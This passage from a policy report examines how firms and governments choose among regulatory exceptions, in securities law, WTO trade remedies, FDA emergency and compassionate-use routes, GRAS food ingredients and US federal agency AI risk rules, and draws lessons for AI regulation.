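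There is some evidence from crowdfunding that fit affects which exemption a business chooses. Over three years, rural small businesses raised 5% of all crowdfunding money but only 1% of all money raised under Regulation D, which includes both 506(b) and 506(c). A business with few investors nearby has more use for an exemption that lets it reach strangers. Even so, about 99% of what rural small businesses raised through these exemptions came under Regulation D, so fit seems to have a small effect on the choice without changing the overall ranking.

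Regulation A shows that it can be hard to tell which option is less burdensome. Tier 2 requires audited accounts and regular reports after the sale, and Tier 1 requires neither. Yet companies chose Tier 2 for 81% of the offerings that the SEC cleared from 2015 to 2024, partly because it lets them raise more money and partly because it exempts them from state review. A Tier 1 offering is subject to review in each state where the company sells, and a typical company using Regulation A seeks investors in 43 states. Tier 2 may therefore be much less work overall, despite its extra federal paperwork.

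Companies that rely directly on Section 4(a)(2) of the Securities Act barely appear in these figures. The section exempts any sale that does not involve a "public offering", and a company can use its general wording without notifying the SEC. Rule 506(b) is a safe harbour under that section, so a company that meets its listed conditions can be sure of qualifying. freewritings.law's *Staff Report from the Office of the Advocate* (2026), a lawyer's commentary on the SEC figures, says that larger companies usually hire an investment bank and that the banks prefer Section 4(a)(2) to Rule 506(b). The SEC's finding that most operating companies using Regulation D are less than three years old may therefore misrepresent who raises money privately. The companies with the best advice appear to choose a vaguer exception over one with clear conditions and a filing. It is unclear whether they do so to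 avoid the filing, since the commentary mentions only "various reasons".

Most of the largest companies did not avoid registration, the strictest route, either. Registered offerings raised about $1.4 trillion in the same year, roughly as much as all exempt offerings combined, which included $1 trillion in offshore sales and resales to large institutions. According to freewritings.law, companies in banking and finance rely overwhelmingly on registration, and technology and energy companies largely do. A registered offering is open to every investor, and a company listed on an exchange already publishes its accounts, so registering adds only a modest burden. Actors also care about what a route lets them do, and the strictest route sometimes lets them do the most, so a model that compares only the burdens of each route would miss part of why they choose it.

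### Antidumping duties and the neglected safeguard clause

World trade rules allow a government to protect an industry from imports for several reasons. Under the safeguard clause, it may do so for a limited time if a surge of imports is causing serious injury, even if the foreign sellers have done nothing wrong. To impose an antidumping duty, it must instead find that a foreign firm has sold its goods for less than "fair value" and that this has injured the domestic industry.

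Governments have restricted imports far more often by alleging unfair trade than by using safeguards. Bown (2002), in *Why are safeguards under the WTO so unpopular?*, counts 150 uses of the original safeguard clause between 1947 and 1994, and 132 antidumping measures in 1993 alone. Finger, in *The Meaning of "Unfair" in United States Import Policy*, reports that the United States averaged 86 antidumping and antisubsidy cases a year in the 1980s, compared with four safeguard cases. Two Washington trade lawyers quoted by Finger called unfair-trade cases the "usual first choice" of industries that want protection. Hansen and Prusa (1995) discuss the rise of this kind of protection in *The Road Most Taken*.

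The safeguard clause is harder to use than antidumping law. Bown (2013) lists a stricter test of injury, a shorter period of protection, possible compensation to the countries affected and, in the United States, the president's power to refuse protection. Safeguards are also meant to cover imports from every country, so they affect friendly trading partners too (Bown and McCulloch 2003). Antidumping law, unlike the safeguard clause, requires proof of unfair pricing, which ought to exclude industries that merely face strong competition.

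In practice, the unfair-pricing test kept out very few cases. The Minneapolis Fed's *Antidumping the free-trade antacid* cites research by Prusa which found that the US Commerce Department had rejected less than 5% of cases since 1980 for lack of unfair pricing. Success was not automatic, because the trade commission that judges injury ruled for the industry only about half the time. Bown and McCulloch say that the legal definitions of unfair trade have little grounding in economics, and Prusa told the Minneapolis Fed that the definition was so broad that it was "almost meaningless". If they are right, the test did little to separate dumping from ordinary competition, and many of these cases belonged under the safeguard clause. The low rejection rate could instead mean that nearly every accusation was sound.

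In 1995 the members of the new World Trade Organization (WTO) made safeguards easier to use. If imports had risen in absolute terms, trading partners could no longer retaliate during a safeguard's first three years. Bown counts 20 safeguard measures from 1995 to 2000, or about three a year, the same as the average since 1947. Governments imposed 333 antidumping measures between 1995 and 1997. The cost model predicts this result if safeguards were still more burdensome than antidumping. The evidence is confounded, however, because the same reform also banned the "voluntary" export limits that governments had often negotiated alongside safeguards, while antidumping law still let them settle a case by having the foreign firm raise its prices.

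The reform also capped the retaliation that a country could face if it lost a dispute, and Bown draws a striking conclusion from the cap. Take a government that does not qualify for the three-year grace period. If it uses the safeguard clause, it owes its trading partners compensation, C. If it imposes an unjustified antidumping duty instead, it owes about the same amount, but only if a partner brings a dispute and wins. With p as the chance of that, the comparison is

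p × C < C, whenever p is less than 1

The penalty for misusing one exception is no larger than what a government must give up to use the proper one. Unless enforcement is certain, a government can therefore expect to lose less by using the wrong exception. More disputes would narrow the difference but could never reverse it. Some governments lost even less. When Switzerland challenged Australia's duties on coated paper, Australia settled by ending the duties and refunding what it had collected, and its paper industry had been protected in the meantime.

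Moreover, a government that loses a trade dispute suffers only if the winner can hurt it by raising tariffs, which do little damage if the winner buys little from the loser. Bown cites two studies suggesting that governments take this into account. One, by Blonigen and Bown, examined US antidumping cases from 1980 to 1998 and found that the threat of retaliation influenced the US authority's decisions.

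Safeguards, the proper route, could also be overturned. By the time of Irwin's *Causing Problems?*, the US trade commission had approved six safeguard cases since 1995. Other countries challenged four of them at the WTO, which found fault with some part of the decision each time. A government that chose the clause written for its situation might owe compensation and still lose at the WTO.

Some of the preference for antidumping is surely innocent. Foreign firms do sometimes sell below fair value, and a government in a dispute with one exporter has a good reason not to restrict imports from everyone else. An industry also starts the process by filing the complaint, and it gets the protection, while any retaliation is likely to fall on exporters in other industries. The industry may be choosing what is best for itself without weighing C at all.

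Bown sees little point in making safeguards even less burdensome to use, since the compensation due in the first three years is already zero in many cases. To discourage misuse of antidumping duties, the alternative to safeguards, he proposes that governments pay disputed duties into an escrow account and lose the money if the WTO finds the duties unjustified. He advises against abolishing antidumping duties because he expects governments would invent something worse.

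### What carries over to AI rules

The most obvious difference from AI is the number of decisions available to study. Agarwal and colleagues could compare supervisors because examiners return to the same banks year after year, and the SEC can count thousands of private offerings a year. Only a few companies develop the most capable AI models, and each company's next model differs from the last, so nobody will obtain a comparable sample of their choices. Rules for ordinary uses of AI, such as hiring software, cover far more actors and could in time produce useful counts. Early counts will need careful interpretation because a company's first choice under a new AI law may reflect a guess about what the law means, whereas lawyers have worked with Rule 506(b) for decades.

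Banking also has ways to check ratings that AI mostly lacks. Two examiners rate the same bank, and if both are too lenient, the bank may later fail publicly. An AI system seldom gets a second, independent classification, and the harm from a wrong one may never come to light. Regulators could easily imitate the rotation on a small scale by having two authorities classify the same sample of systems without seeing each other's answers. This would show how much a classification depends on who makes it.

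Bown's inequality does not depend on a large sample, and it applies to any regime in which an authority that rejects a claim only orders the actor to do what the rules already required. Under such a regime, a provider that wrongly classified its AI system as low-risk would lose nothing by trying, apart from any disadvantage of complying late. The fines in the EU AI Act are meant to prevent this, but they work only if authorities impose them on mistaken claims as well as dishonest ones, and there are good reasons to be lenient about honest mistakes.

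The lesson from trust preferred securities is less certain to apply to AI. Cautious banks ignored the exception because they already held enough capital. A cautious AI developer may already run the required tests but still want an exception to avoid the expense of documentation. If so, the users of a light exception in AI would be a more mixed group than the banks were, and heavy use would be weaker evidence of danger.

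Trade law has the closest parallel to companies' own safety frameworks. WTO members wrote the rules that bind them, and no higher authority can force them to comply. An injured member can only make a violation expensive, and small countries often can't do even that. An AI company that relaxes its own framework is in a similar position. Its risk in choosing the least demanding exception depends on whether customers, employees, investors or governments notice and can penalize the company.

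## Emergency use authorisation and other ways around full medical approval

In the US, a company cannot sell a new drug or vaccine until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it, which normally takes years of controlled trials. The FDA runs several exceptions to this rule, and it checks some users of those exceptions closely and others hardly at all. An emergency use authorisation can bring a product to patients sooner, as can two schemes for seriously ill people who have run out of approved treatments. Makers of food ingredients, whom the FDA also regulates, have a more generous exception because they can decide for themselves that an ingredient is safe.

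### How an emergency use authorisation works

A company can't start the emergency use authorisation process by itself. According to FDA's guidance for industry, *Emergency Use Authorization of Medical Products and Related Authorities* (2017), the US health secretary must first declare that circumstances justify emergency use. The declaration must be based on a finding of an actual or potential emergency (domestic, military or in public health), or of a material threat to national security or to Americans living abroad. The danger must come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear agent, a category that includes new infectious diseases. The secretary doesn't have to wait for people to fall ill. FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization* page lists an August 2025 determination about the New World screwworm, a fly whose larvae eat living flesh, that was based on a significant potential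 for an emergency.

The FDA then considers each product separately. The agent must be capable of causing a serious or life-threatening disease. All the available evidence, taken together, must make it reasonable to believe that the product "may be effective" against that disease. The product's known and potential benefits must outweigh its known and potential risks. And there must be no adequate, approved and available alternative.

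Emergency use authorisation is less demanding than full approval mainly because the standard is that a product "may be effective". *Assessing COVID-19 Emergency Use Authorizations* (Parasidis, Berman and Zettler, 2021) describes the statutory bar as lower than the one for approving drugs, devices or vaccines. The FDA can accept animal studies or laboratory results where controlled trials do not exist yet. Officials must still judge the benefits against the risks before anyone has confirmed the benefits or observed the harms.

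The condition about alternatives narrows the exception as more products gain full approval. An approved product counts as unavailable if supplies can't meet the need, and as inadequate if, for instance, some patients are allergic to it. Only approved products count as alternatives, so a fully approved vaccine in good supply could block the authorisation of a new one, but a vaccine that only has emergency authorisation does not.

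An authorisation also imposes duties on its holder. For an unapproved product, the FDA must, as far as the emergency allows, set conditions to ensure that health workers and recipients are told that the product has only emergency authorisation, what its significant risks are, and how much about it is still unknown. Recipients must also be told that they can refuse it. The manufacturer must keep records and give the FDA access to them, and serious side effects must be monitored and reported. The FDA can also restrict advertising and add conditions for particular kinds of product. It made every authorisation of a Covid-19 test conditional on an assessment of the test with reference panels it had sanctioned, according to *Covid-19 Molecular Diagnostic Testing*, an article in the New England Journal of Medicine. The FDA publishes its reasons for each authorisation in the Federal Register, the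 US government's official journal.

An authorisation has no fixed expiry date. It lasts until the health secretary terminates the declaration behind it, unless the FDA revokes it earlier because the product no longer meets the criteria or public safety requires revocation. If an authorisation lasts more than a year, the FDA must tell the company in writing what is preventing approval and what each side should do about it. The agency also warns that it may reconsider an authorisation issued before an emergency if the company stops working towards approval.

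FDA staff can tell a company that it has picked the wrong exception. When there is little evidence of safety or efficacy, the FDA guidance points towards a clinical trial or expanded access, the older of the two schemes for seriously ill patients. The hospital in the opening example had nobody to redirect it.

### Covid-19 vaccines under three kinds of permission

Britain, the United States and the European Union each allowed the use of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine through a different legal route, all within three weeks in December 2020. Britain issued a temporary authorisation on 2 December to supply an unlicensed medicine against a spreading disease. The FDA issued an emergency use authorisation on 11 December. The European Commission granted a conditional marketing authorisation on 21 December.

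The EU's version comes closest to full approval. It is a licence based on less complete data than usual, and it lasts a year unless the Commission renews it. The company must finish specified studies, and regulators must expect it to be able to supply the missing data. The British and American permissions left the vaccine unlicensed. The FDA fully approved it in August 2021, about eight months after authorising it.

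EU governments could have moved sooner, because EU medicines law let each country authorise temporary supply on its own. Britain, which still applied that law until the end of 2020, used this power. Most EU countries waited for the conditional licence, though Hungary authorised Russia's Sputnik V vaccine nationally in January 2021. The EU's joint purchase of vaccines and worries about public trust may partly explain why most governments preferred the stricter route, so their choice isn't clear evidence that they value strict review for its own sake. It does show that they cared about more than speed, even in a pandemic.

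The burden of an emergency route also depends on how officials run it. The FDA asked vaccine makers for more than the words "may be effective" suggest. In October 2020 it told them to follow trial participants for a median of at least two months after the last dose before applying. It had asked for far less for another group of Covid-19 products.

### The antibody tests of 2020

An antibody test detects signs of a past infection in blood. It can't reliably show whether someone is infected now, and in early 2020 nobody knew how well antibodies protected people from reinfection. The FDA had been authorising tests for active infection since 4 February. Its leaders also wanted antibody tests in use quickly, because reports of infections without symptoms had made it unclear how far the virus had spread.

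On 16 March 2020 the FDA announced that developers could sell antibody tests without an emergency use authorisation. A developer had to validate the test itself, notify the FDA, and state in test reports that the agency had not reviewed the test and that the result could not diagnose or rule out an infection. Shah and Shuren, then senior FDA officials, add in *Insight into FDA's Revised Policy on Antibody Tests* that the agency meant to limit the tests to laboratories with special expertise. But the FDA also listed the tests it had been notified about on its website, as West, Kobokovich and colleagues (2021) point out in *Antibody (Serology) Tests for COVID-19*, and buyers could easily mistake a listing for approval.

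Within two weeks, 37 commercial manufacturers had told the FDA that they planned to sell antibody tests, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA leaders recount flaws in 2020's open-door policy for COVID-19 antibody tests*. By the end of April there were 164. They included established diagnostics firms and companies that had previously marketed scar lotion or "male enhancement powder". One newcomer, Bodysphere, falsely announced that it had an emergency authorisation, and the FDA denied the claim on 31 March. The agency issued its first authorisation for an antibody test, to Cellex, on 1 April.

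Some of the tests were very inaccurate. The city of Laredo, Texas, spent $500,000 on tests, mistakenly believing they would help diagnose active infections. The manufacturer advertised a specificity of 97%, meaning that the test would give a correct negative result for 97 of every 100 people without antibodies. West and colleagues report that the true figure was close to 20%. On 9 April the chairman of a House subcommittee wrote to the FDA about consumer fraud in antibody testing. The subcommittee had found no enforcement to remove fraudulent tests from the market.

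The FDA tightened the policy on 4 May, seven weeks after announcing it. Commercial manufacturers now had to request an emergency authorisation and submit their validation data within 10 business days of notifying the agency or of the new policy, whichever was later. The FDA said it would publicly name those that did not. It also set minimum accuracy levels, which West and colleagues give as 90% for sensitivity (the share of people with antibodies whom the test detects) and 95% for specificity. The government's National Cancer Institute began checking some of the tests independently.

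Even a test that met those minimums had to be used with care. In a town of 1,000 where 50 people have had the virus, a test that just meets the minimums would detect 45 of them and wrongly flag about 48 of the other 950, so slightly more than half of the positive results would be false. With a specificity of 20%, the test would wrongly flag 760 people. Anyone who took a false positive as proof of immunity might have stopped taking precautions.

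By 1 February 2021 the FDA had removed 225 tests from its website, sent 15 warning letters and placed 88 firms on import alert, which lets border officials detain their goods. West and colleagues reported that 240 tests had been barred from distribution by the time they published in May 2021, and that 75 tests for antibodies and similar immune responses were authorised as of mid-April. Removal did not prove that a test was inaccurate, because a developer could also lose its listing by failing to file the required request.

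Jeffrey Shuren, who ran the FDA's device centre, and Timothy Stenzel, its head of diagnostic tests, reviewed the episode in the New England Journal of Medicine in February 2021. In the excerpts in Precision Vaccinations' *U.S. FDA's Experience with COVID-19 Antibody Tests* (2021), they call the March policy "flawed" and write that, given what they had since learned, "we would not have permitted serology tests to be marketed without FDA review". They accept that other causes may have driven the flood of tests, but say their policy "allowed it to happen". Oakes (2021), in *CDRH officials dissect early-pandemic test guidance missteps*, gives two of those causes. The Trump administration promoted antibody tests as a way to reopen the economy and required insurers to provide them at no cost to patients, so demand would have been strong under any FDA policy.

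The department's own auditors, the HHS Office of Inspector General, were more forgiving of the pressure on the FDA in *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies* (2022), which covers the agency's handling of Covid-19 tests from January to May 2020. According to MedTech Dive's summary, the FDA made "calculated decisions" to increase the supply of tests, even though this sometimes meant less accurate tests or inadequate data.

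Less of this was exemption shopping than a reader might infer from the numbers. The notification policy covered every properly validated antibody test, so a firm with a sound test that chose notification over authorisation was using an exception written for it. Firms that skipped the validation or invented their data were breaking the conditions of the exception, not shopping. The firms that came closest to shopping had weak but arguable validation data. They could sell at once under the notification policy but would have struggled to qualify for authorisation. Nobody has published a count of these firms.

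Many firms also took the stricter route when they didn't have to. On 4 May, Shah and Shuren wrote that almost half of the commercial manufacturers' tests were already under formal or preliminary review for emergency authorisation. That review was commercially valuable because it gave laboratories and doctors confidence in a test. The FDA had authorised only 12 antibody tests by then, most of them in the previous few days, so a firm that wanted to supply laboratories in March had an innocent reason to begin with a notification.

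Even after the tightening, certified laboratories that developed their own antibody tests needed only to notify the FDA to keep using them. In August 2020 the health department took away the FDA's power to require review of laboratory-developed tests before use, saying that such review duplicated other regulation.

### Expanded access and the Right to Try Act

Actors do not always choose the exception with the fewest requirements. A patient who wants an unapproved drug usually has to join a clinical trial, but the trial may be full or may exclude people at that stage of the disease, as the Congressional Research Service's *Expanded Access and Right to Try* explains. Expanded access lets such a patient take the drug outside a trial with the FDA's permission. The Right to Try Act of 2018 created another route that does not require this permission, but it has not replaced expanded access.

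| | Expanded access | Right to Try |
|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | Patients with a serious or life-threatening disease and no comparable treatment | Patients with a life-threatening disease who have exhausted approved treatments and cannot join a trial |
| FDA permission | Required | Not required |
| Ethics review | Required, but one member of the board can do it for a single patient; in an emergency it can follow treatment | Not required |
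| Patient's informed consent | Required | Required |
| Drug company's agreement | Required | Required |
| Latest official figures | 2,261 single-patient requests allowed in fiscal year 2023 | 5 drugs in 2024; no published patient count |

The older scheme is less burdensome in practice than the table suggests. Reagan-Udall Foundation's *Expanded Access* (2026), a set of slides partly by FDA staff, explains that a doctor can get permission by telephone in an emergency and send the paperwork within 15 working days. In other cases, a doctor who files a new application must wait up to 30 days, but the FDA often answers much sooner. An FDA official told Congress that the median response time between 2010 and 2015 was four days. The form now takes about 45 minutes to complete.

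FDA's *Expanded Access (Compassionate Use) Submission Data* covers drugs and biological products, such as vaccines and blood products. From fiscal year 2019 to 2023, the agency received 17,964 new applications for single patients and allowed 17,806 (99%). More than half arrived in 2020, most of them emergency requests to the centre that handles biological products, so the five-year total exaggerates normal use. The 2023 figure of 2,288 applications is a better guide, and is nearly double the yearly average for 2010 to 2015, before the new law existed.

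The FDA's *Right to Try Annual Reporting Summary* reports 12 drugs for the period from May 2018 to the end of 2022, 4 for 2023 and 5 for 2024. The FDA's *Annual Summary Reporting Requirements Under the Right to Try Act* (2022) requires companies to tell the agency how many patients they treated, but the agency publishes only the number of drugs, and one drug could have gone to many patients. Nobody outside the agency can therefore work out a ratio between the two schemes.

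Other evidence still points to a large gap. President Trump has claimed that the law saved thousands of lives, but neither the White House nor the FDA supplied patient numbers when FactCheck.org asked for them for its article *No Evidence for Trump's Right to Try Claim* (2026). Holly Fernandez Lynch, a medical ethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, told FactCheck.org of "a handful of reported cases". In a survey of 238 community oncologists, 46% had tried to use expanded access and 14% had tried to use Right to Try. That gap is narrower than the official counts might suggest, perhaps because companies refused doctors' requests.

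The most likely explanation is that a drug company gains little by avoiding an FDA review that takes days and almost always ends in permission. Alison Bateman-House of New York University told FactCheck.org that a company seeking FDA approval for a drug has no real incentive to bypass the agency when providing it early. The FDA can also draw on confidential data from other trials and patients, and may ask for a change in the treatment plan that makes the drug safer to use. Pfizer and Johnson & Johnson have said they support FDA oversight of such use. In the cost formula, Right to Try lowers the amounts for filing and delay but adds risks that the formula's user would have to count under other headings, including harm to the prospects of a drug that may be worth billions if the FDA approves it.

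The American Society of Clinical Oncology opposes right-to-try laws because they remove patient protections without improving access, and some specialists advise colleagues to steer patients towards expanded access instead. Companies can refuse a patient under either scheme. Peter Lurie, a former FDA official, regards companies as a far larger obstacle than the agency.

A doctor must have the manufacturer's letter of authorisation before applying, so the FDA never sees the requests that companies turn down. The 99% approval rate is therefore not the share of patients who get the drug they ask for. The law, though little used, may also have reduced the burden of applying through the FDA. Jeffrey Singer of the Cato Institute, who backed the law and now says it failed, credits it with making the FDA simplify its form.

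Use of Right to Try may increase. An April 2026 executive order directs the FDA and the Drug Enforcement Administration to ease Right to Try access to compounds of ibogaine, a psychedelic drug (*Beyond Psychedelics*, Yale Journal on Regulation, 2026). The published figures stop at 2024, so they don't yet cover any effect of the order.

Cancer drugs offer a second case in which companies seem to pass over an exception. Accelerated approval lets a company rely on a surrogate endpoint, an early measure such as tumour shrinkage used in place of survival, provided that the company later confirms the benefit. RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* reports on a JAMA study that found that most approvals of adult cancer drugs over two decades were regular approvals for expanded uses, based on surrogate endpoints. Regular approval is supposedly stricter,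 but it may have been less demanding in these cases, because a company avoids the duty to confirm the benefit afterwards if the FDA accepts a surrogate endpoint for regular approval.

### Food ingredients "generally recognized as safe"

A company that wants to add a new substance to food in the United States must normally petition the FDA, which has to find the substance safe before anyone sells it. A substance that qualified experts generally recognise as safe (GRAS), such as vinegar, needs no petition. But the company can decide for itself that its substance qualifies, and it does not have to tell the FDA.

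A company therefore has three routes. It can file a petition, or it can reach its own GRAS conclusion and either notify the FDA, which may respond with questions, or tell nobody. Because unannounced conclusions leave no record with the FDA, nobody can measure the share of substances that take each route, and any percentage calculated from FDA files misses the cases that matter most for exemption shopping. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out in 2010 that voluntary notification left the FDA and the public without this information.

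One known pattern looks like shopping. A company that has notified the FDA about a substance can ask the agency to stop evaluating the notice, for instance when its questions become awkward, and then sell the substance on the strength of the company's own conclusion. The FDA's reasons, given in August 2026, for proposing to end the silent route included weak analyses behind companies' own conclusions and products that stayed on the market after the agency stopped evaluating a notice (Holland & Knight, 2026). A company may have an innocent reason to withdraw a notice, such as improving its data, but it is harder to find an innocent reason for continuing to sell the substance in the meantime.

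The proposal of 11 August 2026 would make the notice compulsory, a change that Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, told the FDA in March 2025 to pursue. According to Gibson Dunn's *FDA Proposes Mandatory GRAS Notification for Food Substances* (2026), it has seven exceptions, including substances that the FDA has already authorised by regulation and those for which it has accepted a notice. Bills in Congress would also reform the system. Public comments on the proposed rule close on 9 December 2026. If the FDA adopts the rule unchanged, it will take effect 60 days after publication, and companies will then have another 18 months to comply, according to Manatt's *FDA Closing the GRAS Loophole?* (2026).

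Under the change, a company would have to notify the FDA but still would not need its permission. Arnall Golden Gregory's *Self-GRAS No More?* (2026) stresses that the company could sell a substance before filing the notice and while the agency reviewed it. The change would make use of the exception more public and an FDA objection more likely, but the company would still make the first decision.

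Substances already on the market would get an easier path. Covington's *FDA Issues Proposed Rule on Substances Generally Recognized as Safe (GRAS)* (2026) describes the "streamlined submission" as essentially a notification about the substance and how companies use it. Beveridge & Diamond's *No More GRAS Self-Affirmations?* (2026) adds that companies would not have to send their safety data initially. Companies could use this path for a year after the rule takes effect, and the FDA could ask for a full notice later. Because the path covers any substance on the market when the rule takes effect, a company with a doubtful ingredient would have a reason to launch it before that date. The EU AI Act's treatment of systems already on the market creates the same incentive.

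A court may strike down the rule. Lawyers at Arnall Golden Gregory expect a serious challenge, and some commentators argue that the FDA has no statutory power to compel notices. The agency itself used to hold that requiring them would take too many resources. For now, proceeding without notice remains legal.

### What made these exceptions hard or easy to exploit

The antibody episode comes closest to a fair test of product-specific review, because two exceptions covered the same kind of product in the same months. Developers could sell a test after notifying the FDA and vouching for it themselves, but they had to let officials see their data to get an authorisation. The comparison is imperfect because developers with good data were probably more willing to apply. Review was also fallible. *Predictive values, uncertainty, and interpretation of serology tests for the novel coronavirus* notes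 that the FDA later revoked the authorisations of two antibody tests, from AutoBio and Chembio. Still, sellers without supporting data had little chance of passing a review, but could enter the market through notification.

Yet Right to Try also lacks product-specific review, and it did not lead to a surge of products. This is probably because the sellers wanted different things from the regulator. A drug company that supplies an experimental treatment usually hopes to win approval for it later, so it has a reason to keep the FDA informed. A lotion seller that bought a batch of antibody tests to resell in April 2020 had no such application to protect. A food company that does not disclose its own GRAS conclusion may never need the FDA's approval for that substance. Review before use therefore matters most for actors who will not need the regulator's approval later.

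An emergency authorisation lasts only as long as the declaration behind it, so a company that wants to keep selling has to work towards approval. The March 2020 policy set no such deadline for makers of antibody tests, who could in principle have kept selling under notification for as long as the policy lasted. The 10-day filing rule introduced in May changed that, but required nothing new from a firm that already had sound data. A GRAS conclusion never expires, so a company relying on one has no such reason to seek approval. The same issue of whether companies have a reason to return to the normal rules arises wherever their own AI safety policies or the EU AI Act's emergency derogation allow a temporary departure.

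Revocation offers limited protection because it comes after people have used the product. The FDA could remove an antibody test from its list, but West and colleagues found that it did not recall the ones already sold. A regulator also cannot revoke an exception if it does not know that anyone is using it. The FDA could clear its list within months because the developers on it had notified the agency in 2020. It has no comparable list of the ingredients that companies have judged to be safe without telling it.

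## Waivers, extensions and reclassification in US federal agencies

Most US federal agencies must publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses and mark the ones that fall under the strict rules. This leaves a better record of exceptions than exists for the food ingredients that companies judge safe in private, which outsiders can't count. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, writes the AI rules and combines the inventories into one file, which leaves out the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and national security systems. In its reply to comments on the draft rules, OMB (2024) recorded that some commenters feared agencies would use the national security exclusion to shield law enforcement and immigration systems with only a slight security purpose, but the inventories can't show whether any agency did.

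OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a March 2024 memorandum known as M-24-10, gave agencies until 1 December 2024 to adopt a list of minimum practices for "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI or stop using it. In April 2025 the Trump administration replaced it with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), which merged the two categories into "high-impact" AI and set a new deadline of 3 April 2026. Its minimum practices include testing before deployment, an impact assessment with independent review, monitoring, human oversight and a way for people to appeal.

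### Who grants each exception

M-25-21 presumes that AI is high-impact in 15 categories of use, from medical diagnosis to hiring. An agency can rebut the presumption for a particular system by making a "determination". The table lists this with the other exceptions.

| Exception | Who decides | On what finding | Who learns of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determination (M-24-10) | The agency's Chief AI Officer, in person | A documented risk assessment shows that the use doesn't meet the definition | OMB within 30 days; the public through a summary |
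| Determination (M-25-21) | Any "appropriate agency official", who notifies the Chief AI Officer in writing | The use doesn't meet the definition | OMB on request; the public through a summary |
| Waiver (both) | The Chief AI Officer, in person | Meeting a requirement would raise overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations | OMB within 30 days; the public through a summary |
| Extension (M-24-10 only) | OMB | The use can't feasibly comply in time, and the agency has interim safeguards and a plan | The public, through the inventory |
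| Pilot (M-25-21 only) | The Chief AI Officer | The programme is limited in scale and duration | The agency's central records; the inventory gives the stage |
| Pre-deployment (both) | Nobody | The system is still in development or the agency is still acquiring it | The inventory gives the stage |

The waiver hardly changed between the two memoranda, but the determination became much easier to make. The Chief AI Officer no longer has to make it, but can overrule it at any time. A determination also frees a system from every minimum practice, while a waiver lifts only the ones it names.

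Determinations may be less public in practice than the table suggests. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) gave agencies until 3 April 2026 to publish a summary of each waiver, but set no such deadline for determinations. In the inventory, a determination appears mainly as one of four possible answers to whether a use is high-impact.

### The extensions of December 2024

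By 16 December 2024, agencies had identified 227 rights- or safety-impacting uses, and 206 of them (91%) had an extension of up to a year, according to the federal Chief Information Officers Council's *2024 AI Use Case Inventory* (2024). Agencies most often wanted more time for independent evaluations, for reducing newly discovered risks and for impact assessments. OMB weighed their reasons, their plans for managing the risks in the meantime, and the disruption to government services of taking a system offline.

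Nine in ten of those subject to the rule obtained relief, more likely because eight months was too short for the work than because they were avoiding the rule. An extension was not an easy exception to get, because the agency had to concede that its system affected people's rights or safety and then persuade OMB. It could instead have asked its own Chief AI Officer for a waiver, or for a determination that the system fell outside the rules. The published count covers only extensions that OMB granted, so it doesn't show how often OMB refused.

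The 206 extensions should be compared only with the 227 rights- or safety-impacting uses reported in December, not with later totals. OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2024) listed 1,757 uses from 37 agencies on 17 December. The 23 January version, OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2025), listed 2,133 uses from 41 agencies, including 351 rights- or safety-impacting uses. Four agencies missing from the December list (Justice, Education, Transportation and the National Credit Union Administration) account for the whole increase, and Justice alone accounts for the 124 additional rights- or safety-impacting uses. Dividing 206 by 351 to get 59% would therefore assume that none of the Justice Department's uses had an extension.

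OMB had said it would not renew any extension, so the last ones should have ended by 1 December 2025. M-25-21 abolished extensions but gave all agencies until April 2026, four months after the last extension could have ended. A new administration made that change, so it is not evidence of whether agencies were shopping for exemptions. However, it left agencies that had met the first deadline no better off than those that had missed it.

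### Determinations and blank fields in the 2025 inventory

The 2025 inventory lists 3,611 uses, of which agencies marked 445 as high-impact. *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a public register rebuilt from OMB's machine-readable file, lists another 110 with the answer "Presumed High-Impact, but Not High-impact". A search of the file for "high-impact" returns both groups, or 555 uses. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives the same totals, but its growth rate of 105% is measured from the December 2024 count. The inventory grew by 69% from the January count.

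The share of uses under the strict rules fell from 16.5% to 12.3%. NASA accounts for some of the drop. It reported 425 uses, up from 18 the year before, and a spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency had begun to include research projects (FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*). Without NASA in either year, the share fell from 16.6% to 13.9%.

FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* found that most agencies never mention waivers and that the Department of Energy was one of the few with a waiver in use. The waiver exempts a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory from independent review. The department classifies the tool as not high-impact, so the review was apparently not required anyway.

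An agency shopping for exemptions and an honest agency would both produce this pattern of 110 determinations and hardly any waivers. A waiver suits a high-impact system for which some safeguard would be harmful or unworkable. Such systems should be rare, whereas harmless systems that happen to fall into a broad category should be common.

Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) tracks the same systems over time, matching more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories by agency and name. Among those that agencies had marked as rights- or safety-impacting in 2024, 175 (85%) kept a high-impact label in 2025 and 32 lost it. The 32 include nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department, and some of the 32 sort threats for FBI field offices or support investigations. In more than half of the cases, the agency explained that the AI did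 not form the "principal basis" of a decision. Eight uses gained the high-impact label, including tools for health care billing and diagnosis.

A determination now requires so little that, if agencies had relabelled every system they could, far more than 15% should have moved. Wholesale shopping therefore looks unlikely. Selective shopping remains possible, because an agency would gain most by relabelling the few systems for which compliance is burdensome and the claim is at least arguable. The matching is also incomplete, because about 144 of the 351 uses that agencies had marked in the final 2024 count have no match in 2025. Some of those uses will have ended, but others may be missing because an agency renamed or redescribed the system. And because the definition and the procedure changed together, we can't tell which change led agencies to relabel the 32 systems.

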